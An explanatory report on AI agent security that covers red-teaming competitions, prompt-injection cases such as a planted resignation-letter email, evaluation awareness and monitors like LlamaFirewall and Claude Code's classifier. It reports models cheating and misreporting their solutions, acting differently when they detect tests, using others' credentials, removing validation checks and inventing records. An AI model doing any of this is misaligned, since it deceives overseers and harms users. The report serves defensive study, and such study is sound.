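The rules favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to Dana would have to guess what she had asked her assistant and which tools it had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable these models are to a single-turn attack. An attacker who could send several messages and learn from the replies might succeed more often.

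The competition also showed that one attack can work across many scenarios and models. Participants found a template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can therefore learn more from a few attacks that broke a strong model than from many that broke a weak one.

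*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's CAISI, argues that competitions are particularly useful for testing models that already resist known attacks. But competitions cost more to repeat than benchmarks, and a few skilled participants can strongly influence the results.

### Why the two sets of rates aren't comparable

The 2025 results of 20 to 60% after one query are not directly comparable with the later competition's rates of 0.5 to 8.5%, so the gap does not by itself show that agents had become more secure. The earlier figures are shares of scenarios, based on attacks chosen because they had worked, while the later ones are shares of all attempts, including every idea that failed.

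The difference almost disappears if we count the 2025 challenge by attempts. Attacks succeeded in 3.4% of attempts in that challenge (62,000 of 1.8 million) and 3.2% in the later competition (8,648 of 271,588). Gray Swan gives rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models in the 2025 challenge. The averages of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct attacks must have been calculated differently, because the overall average published with them is 12.7%, not 3.4%.

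Even the similar totals of 3.4% and 3.2% don't show that security stayed the same. The 2025 challenge included direct attacks and counted some forbidden text as a success, while the later one usually required a harmful action that was also concealed. The models also differed, and most in the later competition ran with extended reasoning switched off.

Within one competition, the success rate depends just as much on what is counted. Participants in the later competition could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and they made 67,634 submissions. Dividing the successes by submissions instead of attempts raises the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%. Rerunning only selected successful attacks raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 8.5% to 45%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.5% to 2.5%. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* cites an Anthropic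 test in which targeted attacks fooled Claude Opus 4.5 more than 30% of the time. A developer choosing a model for Dana's assistant should compare rates only if they come from the same test.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

An AI company can run an automated attacker whenever it changes a model, whereas a competition ends after a few weeks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company built to test the agent in its web browser, Atlas. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections that make the agent do something harmful.

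OpenAI's attacker first drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers, who don't normally see the agent's reasoning.

Reinforcement learning suits this problem because a harmful task may take many steps and the attacker may not know until the end whether the attack has worked. OpenAI says its attacker could direct an agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that hadn't appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

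In OpenAI's example, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead.

OpenAI used such attacks to train a new version of the agent and improve the safeguards around it. The Decoder reports that the updated agent notices this injection and asks the user what to do. This shows that OpenAI fixed the attack it had found, but it published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the agent improved against other attacks.

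OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. The Decoder objects that scams exploit human weaknesses, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI is responsible for fixing. The objection is fair about responsibility, but OpenAI's conclusion that it must keep searching for new attacks would still hold until somebody fixed the flaw.

OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-Red, on 15 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI trains GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a genuine failure and the defenders for resisting, so each side faces a stronger opponent as training continues.

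OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained with GPT-Red, had one-sixth as many failures on a test of direct prompt injections as GPT-5.5, its leading model from four months earlier (The Hacker News, 2026). The figure is OpenAI's own and covers only direct injections. Resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it without any planted instructions.

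### The four faults NVIDIA keeps finding

Some of the most serious problems are outside the model. A red team at the chipmaker NVIDIA spent six months testing agents, from simple programming tools to assistants that run all the time. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, reports that the agents the team exploited usually had the same faults.

The most common weakness was a lack of access control. Several agents held one employee's credentials but took requests from anyone authorised to use the company's internal network. Someone who couldn't open that employee's files could ask the agent to open them, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. NVIDIA recommends that an agent respond only to named users and have no more access than the person making the request.

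NVIDIA's team considers arbitrary code execution the most damaging fault. Many developers give their agents a general tool for running commands to avoid writing a separate tool for each job. An attacker who can influence what the model writes may then be able to run programs on the computer. A list of approved commands offers limited protection, because ordinary programming involves installing packages and running tests, and both can run an attacker's code. Even an agent that can only write files may be dangerous if another program later executes instructions from one of those files. NVIDIA advises developers to leave out the command tool if they can, and otherwise to isolate it and restrict where the agent can write.

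With unrestricted outbound network access, the testers could send data out and connect directly to the computer running the agent. Where the network blocked such connections, the testers had to do everything through conversation with the agent, which was slower and less reliable. NVIDIA recommends blocking every outside address except those the agent needs. In EchoLeak, researchers got data out through an approved Microsoft service, so it is also necessary to check what the approved addresses can do.

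The remaining fault was exposed secrets. The testers found passwords and access keys in files, command histories and the settings of the environment where agents ran. Blocking the network did not fully protect these secrets, because the testers could sometimes get an agent to reveal them in the chat. NVIDIA recommends keeping long-lived credentials out of the agent's environment and supplying temporary ones with narrow permissions when a task needs them. The LiteLLM attackers exploited the same fault in ordinary software.

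NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each fault, so its findings can't show how common these problems are in other companies. It also sells products for building and isolating agents. But a developer can check for all four faults before release, and some of the checks have yes-or-no answers. For example, whether an unauthorised colleague can use Dana's assistant doesn't depend on how cleverly that colleague writes.

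### Checking what a change has done

Once a team has a set of known attacks and a list of configuration faults, it can test for both again whenever it changes the model, a tool or the standing instructions. Software engineers call this regression testing, because the aim is to find things that used to work and no longer do.

*aiAuthZ* tested spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from its instructions. On one model, the number of successful attacks rose from 0 to 2 out of 20 with spotlighting, and the model made exactly the payment that the attacker wanted. Two cases could easily be chance, but a developer who saw them would have reason to run more tests before adding the defence.

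Repeating the same attacks gives a fairer comparison between versions than running two separate competitions. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because some of the attacks came from people who had already broken it, while Gemini 3 Pro had not been in the competition. This can't explain the whole difference. The researchers took at most nine attacks per scenario from each model, so no more than 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked again, the other attacks would have worked on it about 36% of the time.

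The same test can compare different settings of one model. Attacks on Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, worked in 30% of trials when the model reasoned before acting and in 35% when it didn't. The reasoning version did better even though the selection of attacks put it at a disadvantage, since it was the version used in the competition.

Such comparisons need attacks that sometimes succeed. AgentDojo's stock attack can't show which of two models is more secure if both resist it every time, though it can still show that a new version has become worse. Developers therefore have to keep adding attacks that work on current models and retain enough old ones to compare a new version with the previous one.

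## What does testing before release miss?

Suppose the developer of Dana's assistant runs 1,000 test tasks without a failure. That is good evidence that failures are uncommon. But a few hundred users can complete 1,000 tasks in a day, so rare failures may still occur, and an attacker can keep trying to cause one. The assistant may also change after it passes the tests. Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

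### Rare failures

A test record with no failures puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, and that limit is often higher than people expect. If the assistant fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

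This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* applies it to drug trials, where a side effect not seen in 1,000 people may still affect up to 0.3% of later patients.

The same 0.3% ceiling applies to the assistant's 1,000 clean tasks. At that rate, it would fail 300 times in 100,000 actions. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 tasks are too few to show that. The developer would need 300,000 clean trials to lower the ceiling to one failure in 100,000. A small test can easily miss a serious failure. Anthropic's three break-ins occurred during 141,006 test runs, and at that rate a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including even one.

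The ceiling is a deliberately cautious upper limit, and it can mislead people who treat it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit in a further prediction or decision may cause problems. For example, a developer comparing two models by their ceilings could reject the safer one merely because it had gone through fewer tests. The paper recommends combining the clean record with other knowledge about the event, such as how often earlier versions failed.

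The rule also assumes that the test tasks are like a random sample of the real ones. A developer can come close to this for accidents by drawing tasks from real requests. This sampling doesn't work for attacks, because the attacker chooses the input and will look for one the developer didn't test.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again, and sending Dana hundreds of emails costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the 2026 competition, 0.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 92% chance within 500.

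Putting the 0.3% ceiling into the same formula gives a 78% chance of at least one success within 500 attempts, even though the test found no failures. This is a worst case, and treating it as a forecast would be the mistake that the paper on informative priors describes.

The formula can also be badly wrong if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose an attack always works on one inbox in 200 and never on the other 199. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but 500 attempts on one inbox are no more likely to succeed than a single attempt, so the formula greatly overstates the danger to any one person. It understates the danger if the attacker learns from each failure, because *p* then rises with each attempt.

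An early US government evaluation found both effects. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo to test agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one experiment, the attacker had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

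If every attack had succeeded 57% of the time and the attempts had been independent, at least one of 25 tries would almost certainly have worked. The average reached only 80%, at least partly because the goals differed so much in difficulty. CAISI found that some attacks worked well over 57% of the time and others much less often. Repetition matters most for attacks between these extremes, because it adds little to those that nearly always or almost never work. For example, an attack with a 5% chance per attempt would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent tries.

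The evaluation also measured what happens when attackers adapt. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in AgentDojo's simulated office. Red teamers from the American and British institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time on the test tasks, and the new attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other settings. The model is now obsolete, but the increase shows that testing with a fixed list of attacks may greatly understate how often an attacker who studies the target can succeed.

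### Changes after the test

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and stored data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that update their memory and search indexes during use, including some that also change how they choose actions. The survey lists such self-modification among the field's open problems. One extra note in memory can create more than a hundred new combinations of an agent's parts, none of which the original test covered.

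The model can change too. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recounts that OpenAI had to roll back an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. Users therefore got a changed model twice, with the update and again with the rollback.

Replacing one company's model with another's can have a much larger effect. Gray Swan now tests current models with 15 indirect prompt injections and publishes the results in a tracker. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the probability of compromise ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from NVIDIA. If a developer switched Dana's assistant to a cheaper model, the old test results might no longer hold.

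Sometimes the model changes between the test and the release. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version of the model that Anthropic later released as Claude Mythos 5.2, and that the early version was better at AI research than the released one. METR was estimating how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research, so the test could have overstated what the released model can do.

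Other changes happen without the developer's involvement, as when the postmark-mcp package began copying emails. Attackers can also plant text in an agent's memory, where it can affect the agent's behaviour long after the original conversation. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attacks. The damage is harder to undo if several agents share the memory. A benchmark that gives the agent an empty memory at the start of each task can't detect such an attack.

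The 1,000 clean trials support the 0.3% ceiling only for the version the developer tested. To apply that ceiling to a new version, the developer has to argue that the change doesn't affect safety. The Hong Kong experiments with pairs of safe updates showed that this is hard to do by inspecting the change alone.

### Differences between the test and real use

Even an unaltered agent may have different permissions and data after release, and may work with different people or agents. If the test folder contains three sample budgets and no salary list, the test can't show whether the assistant would send the salary list to Tom. A test with a calendar that always responds immediately won't show whether the assistant would wait or look for another way to access the real calendar when it stops responding.

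In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that tests may also give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than it will have later. Most tests examine a model in isolation. Testing OpenAI's agents one at a time would not have produced the message board they used in the attack on Hugging Face.

Short tests can also miss failures that arise in longer tasks. Jing and colleagues report that many systems look safer in tests with a single exchange than in realistic sessions, where an attacker can steer the model gradually. Long tasks can also go wrong without an attacker, because actions that may each be permissible can together cause harm. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after incidents like this. It concluded that tests should match the mix of tasks and the length of runs that a model will have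 in real use.

These differences can also make a model look less safe in testing than it is in use. For example, a company that relied only on OpenAI's July test setup would probably have overestimated how often the same models attack their surroundings in the ChatGPT harness.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed each model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that identified it as a test.

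They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two groups. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families (from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

The benchmark measures how well models can answer the question when asked, not whether they would consider it unprompted. Asking may also make a model more suspicious. Using AUROC reduces this problem, because raising every score equally doesn't change how the transcripts rank. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the question might raise suspicion more for some transcripts than others. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which no one has tested.

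#### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study, which was published on 3 November 2026. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones.

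All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This seems to be because many misidentified the test's purpose. The success rate was 61.3% when a model correctly inferred that it should respect the warning, but 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection. In the second case, the model would have had reason to treat the warning as a planted instruction and ignore it. Infobae reports that the researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

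*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another experiment that found the opposite effect. Peralice put two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

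The work took a couple of days and the comparison used one environment, so peralice calls the results tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, and misreported what some of its solutions did. Its near-perfect record in most of the trap environments may therefore come partly from an ability to recognise traps.

Anthropic's own audits suggest that a model's awareness of being tested often affects its choices. The company used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company connected such signs to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether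 those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

Other evidence is mixed on whether reasoning about being tested changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most small effects on open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often.

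#### What recognition does to the evidence

Suppose a model recognises 70% of the tests and never misbehaves when it does. Only about 300 of 1,000 clean trials would then show how it behaves when it thinks the task is real. For those tasks, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour of 3/300, or 1%, instead of 0.3%. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean trials would provide information about its behaviour in real use.

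Training can make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research to train models not to pursue hidden aims, known as scheming. The models took fewer covert actions afterwards, but they had also become more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, and it's impossible to tell how much from the drop in covert actions alone.

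Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that tests can also make a system look worse than it is in real use. A developer who assumes that the real system is worse than the tested one might hold back a usable system, or retrain it to remove a fault that appears only in tests.

### Staged release, continuous testing and more realistic tests

The usual reply to these limits is that testing can continue after release. In a staged release, the developer first gives the system to its own staff or a small group of customers, often with limited permissions, and extends access only if the results are good. This provides far more trials than a typical test, under real conditions. If 200 people each give the system ten tasks a day for 20 working days, it completes 40,000 tasks. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would have about a 98% chance of occurring at least once in that period, compared with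 only about 10% in the original 1,000 tests.

OpenAI's internal use of its long-running model was a stage of this kind. In response to the incidents, the company paused, turned the failures into new tests and rebuilt its safeguards. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in production.

A staged release can reveal only the failures that somebody notices, and a victim of a well-designed data theft may see nothing unusual. It also reveals less about attacks than about accidents, because a criminal may ignore a system with 200 pilot users and attack it once it has 200,000. If the developer adds permissions at each stage, the earlier results don't cover the new permissions. For example, a month in which the assistant could only read Dana's mail is weak evidence about what it will do once it can send mail.

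Continuous testing handles change better than testing only before release, because it combines regression tests after each update with a search for new faults between updates. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures. Infobae reports that the audits found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing validation checks that were in the way, and inventing records without telling the user.

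But a developer can retest only after changes it knows about. The company behind Dana's calendar tool may change its server without telling anyone. Every user's assistant also builds up a different memory, and testing each one after every new note would be impractical.

More realistic test environments could reduce both the gap between test and real conditions and the effect of evaluation awareness, even without removing every sign of a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a strange request makes a model suspect a test, the same request will probably make it suspicious in real use, so the test result still applies. An artificial mail server is more of a problem because the model will never encounter it outside the test.

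Developers can look for tests that don't seem real to a model by comparing how often it mentions being tested in their tests and in real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a new model, Beam, and finds similar rates, except in a test of attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. The report adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so similar rates don't prove that the tests seemed real.

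Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test environment realistic enough to convince one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can detect even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Realistic tests are also often slow and expensive, according to Ziosi and colleagues, so a developer may run fewer of them. After 100 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% after 1,000.

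Outsiders have had little chance to check how well companies' tests predict real behaviour. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week project inside OpenAI to examine this question (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Monitoring after release is also largely voluntary and fragmented, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. If one company finds a dangerous fault in a model during a pilot, another company using the same model may not hear about it.

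A staged release also finds a failure by letting it happen to someone. That may be acceptable if the assistant moves a meeting to the wrong day, since Dana can move it back. But if it emails the salary list to Tom during the pilot, Dana can't get the list back, even if the developer can fix the assistant before anyone else is affected.

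## How do guardrails that use a model to judge behaviour work?

If Dana's assistant attaches the salary list to its reply, a runtime guardrail has to detect this before the harness sends the email. A monitor is a guardrail that uses a second model or a classifier (a smaller program trained to sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe) to judge the assistant's actions. It can miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. How often it makes each mistake depends partly on what it reads.

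### One poisoned email, four places to check

Suppose Dana's assistant opens the forged email from Tom, which includes a paragraph in faint text asking for other files from the folder. A developer could place a monitor at any of four points between that email and the theft.

An input monitor reads text before it enters the prompt. It would read the body of the email and estimate how likely the text is to contain planted instructions. The harness could then drop the email, cut out the suspect paragraph, or pass everything on with a warning. The monitor is likely to catch a paragraph that tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions, since few legitimate emails do that. It is more likely to miss one that politely asks for the payroll file and gives an accountant's address, in the kind of ordinary business wording that worked in EchoLeak. It also can't use the assistant's behaviour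 as evidence, because it judges the email before the assistant has reacted to it.

A tool-call monitor reads each call the agent proposes, usually alongside the user's request, and decides whether the harness should carry it out. If the email has fooled the assistant, the next call might send the salary list to an address that Dana never mentioned. The monitor can block that call without reading the email, because Dana asked only for a reply to Tom with the budget attached. But a call contains little information, so if the attachment has a name like "Q3 figures", the monitor can't tell whether it holds the budget or the salary list unless it can also read the file.

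A sequence monitor reads the record of the run so far and compares it with the task. For example, it might detect that an assistant given a question about a budget has searched for "payroll", opened the salary list and saved a copy under another name. Each step could pass on its own, but together they don't look like answering the budget question, and the monitor can stop the run before the assistant writes any email. But the record doesn't include what happens inside the tools, so a sequence monitor would have missed the hidden recipient that postmark-mcp added to emails.

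A reasoning monitor reads the agent's chain of thought and looks for a plan that departs from the task. It may catch the theft earliest, after the assistant writes that it will look for the payroll file but before it searches for it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models commonly state such plans openly, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also wrote that the attack was out of scope. But Dana's assistant may write nothing so revealing. If it has mistaken the faint paragraph for part of Tom's request, its reasoning will sincerely describe helping Tom. Baker also warns in *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability* that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to behaviour as models improve.

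### LlamaFirewall

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source guardrails that Meta uses in its own products. Two of them are monitors. PromptGuard 2 checks incoming text, and AlignmentCheck checks the agent's reasoning and actions, though the researchers still call AlignmentCheck experimental.

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for explicit tricks, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions or text that imitates the hidden formatting of a prompt. Its larger version has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens of text on a data-centre chip. The previous version was meant to detect any attempt to redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because a classifier that isn't given the user's task can't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate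 requests.

The researchers tested both versions on a private collection of attacks and harmless texts. When they set each version to flag 1% of the harmless English texts, the old one caught 21.2% of the attacks and the new one 97.5%. Yet the old version had a slightly higher AUROC (0.987 against 0.98), which measures how well a classifier ranks attacks above harmless texts. AUROC averages over every setting, including many that no one would use because they flag a large share of ordinary mail. A developer choosing a monitor for Dana should therefore compare how many attacks each one catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

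AlignmentCheck uses a much larger general-purpose model, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, without special training. It receives the user's goal and the agent's record, and looks for signs that the agent has started to pursue something else. In the researchers' example, a travel-planning agent reads a poisoned review site and begins to summarise the user's chat history to send to a stranger. PromptGuard should drop the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck should halt the agent when it turns to the chat history, before it makes the web request that would send the summary.

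On Meta's benchmark of 300 attacks and 300 harmless tasks in a simulated smartphone, AlignmentCheck caught more than 80% of hijackings and raised false alarms less than 4% of the time. Chennabasappa and colleagues also ran both monitors over recordings of ten models doing the AgentDojo tasks:

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
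| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

PromptGuard 2 missed 43% of the attacks that would have succeeded, compared with 2.5% on the private collection. The AgentDojo attack is presented as an important message and doesn't necessarily use the tricks that PromptGuard is meant to detect. AlignmentCheck caught more attacks but also stopped more harmless work. It reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, which means that it flagged about one in ten of the harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, compared with fewer than 4% on Meta's benchmark.

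The scoring favoured the monitors because it counted an attack as stopped if a monitor flagged the recording at any point, even after the agent had paid the attacker. The agents' behaviour was already recorded, so the test couldn't show what an agent would do after a monitor blocked it.

### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that can answer these prompts for the user. Users were approving 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, but Anthropic suspected that many users had stopped reading the prompts. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, the same users rejected it 39% of the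 time.

Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read files, because reading changes nothing, and edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review and undo the edits. The classifier must approve most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A separate input monitor scans what the tools return. If it finds something that looks like planted instructions, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning for the agent.

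The classifier is a language model, initially Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example through a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. An attacker who hijacks the agent through a web page therefore still needs the classifier to allow the agent's action, and the classifier hasn't read the page.

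Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Including the prose and tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. When the user's messages were removed along with the prose and tool results, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The chosen version leaves out tool results, so if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

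The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the same model reads the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and on artificial attempts to steal data:

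| | False alarms on ordinary calls (10,000) | Missed real dangerous actions (52) | Missed artificial data thefts (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 real cases are the most relevant to accidents because in them the agent was trying to help and went too far, like the hypothetical assistant that logged in as the finance director to get Tom's budget. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

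In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had permitted the action. For example, it identified that a command would overwrite a project's shared history, but treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) as consent. Anthropic hasn't found wording for the classifier's instructions that fixes this without making the classifier worse overall.

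When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry. But retries also give an agent more chances to get a dangerous action through. If each version of the action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time, though similar versions won't be fully independent.

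When Claude delegates work to a second agent, that agent receives Claude's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so anything in the instruction looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when Claude delegates, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user asked. The classifier runs again when the second agent reports back, in case something that agent read has hijacked it. If this check finds a problem, the results come with a warning.

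#### Compared with people

Anthropic also compared the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

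The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. Together they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. But the testers worked in a practice environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Dana might look harder at a prompt about her company's salary list. Anthropic, which designed the study and sells the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

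Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This result provides little evidence of the classifier's effect, because the average success rate was only 0.09% without the classifier and the other permission checks. If each model faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. A pilot by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, was a harder test. Its invented attacks got past the classifier 12% of the time before Anthropic strengthened it, and 7% afterwards.

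### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare enough. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions finds 9 of the 10. If it also flags 1% of harmless actions, it raises 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 1,009 alarms is real, and reviewing them all at a minute each would take almost 17 hours a day.

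Even a good monitor, one that catches 90% of harmful actions and flags only 1% of harmless ones, raises mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. If there were 10 harmful actions and 99,990 harmless ones a day, it would flag 9 of the harmful actions and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. For half of the alarms to be real, it could flag only 9 harmless actions a day, or about one in 11,000.

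Most monitors give each action a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones. Reducing both missed harmful actions and false alarms requires a better monitor, which might have more information or more time to reason.

Claude Code's second stage removes most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears some harmful actions that the first stage caught. At the error rates from Anthropic's tests on real actions, the first stage alone would catch about nine of the 10 harmful actions and raise 8,500 false alarms a day. Both stages together would catch about eight and raise 400. The second stage has time to reason, but it reviews only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can't catch any that the first stage missed.

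Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. If a false alarm only makes an agent try another way, 400 a day across a company may go almost unnoticed. If each one wakes an engineer, the engineers will soon treat alarms the way Claude Code's users treated permission prompts. The harm from a miss also varies. Dana's developer could set a high threshold for moving meetings, which Dana can reverse, and a low one for sending files outside the company, which she can't.

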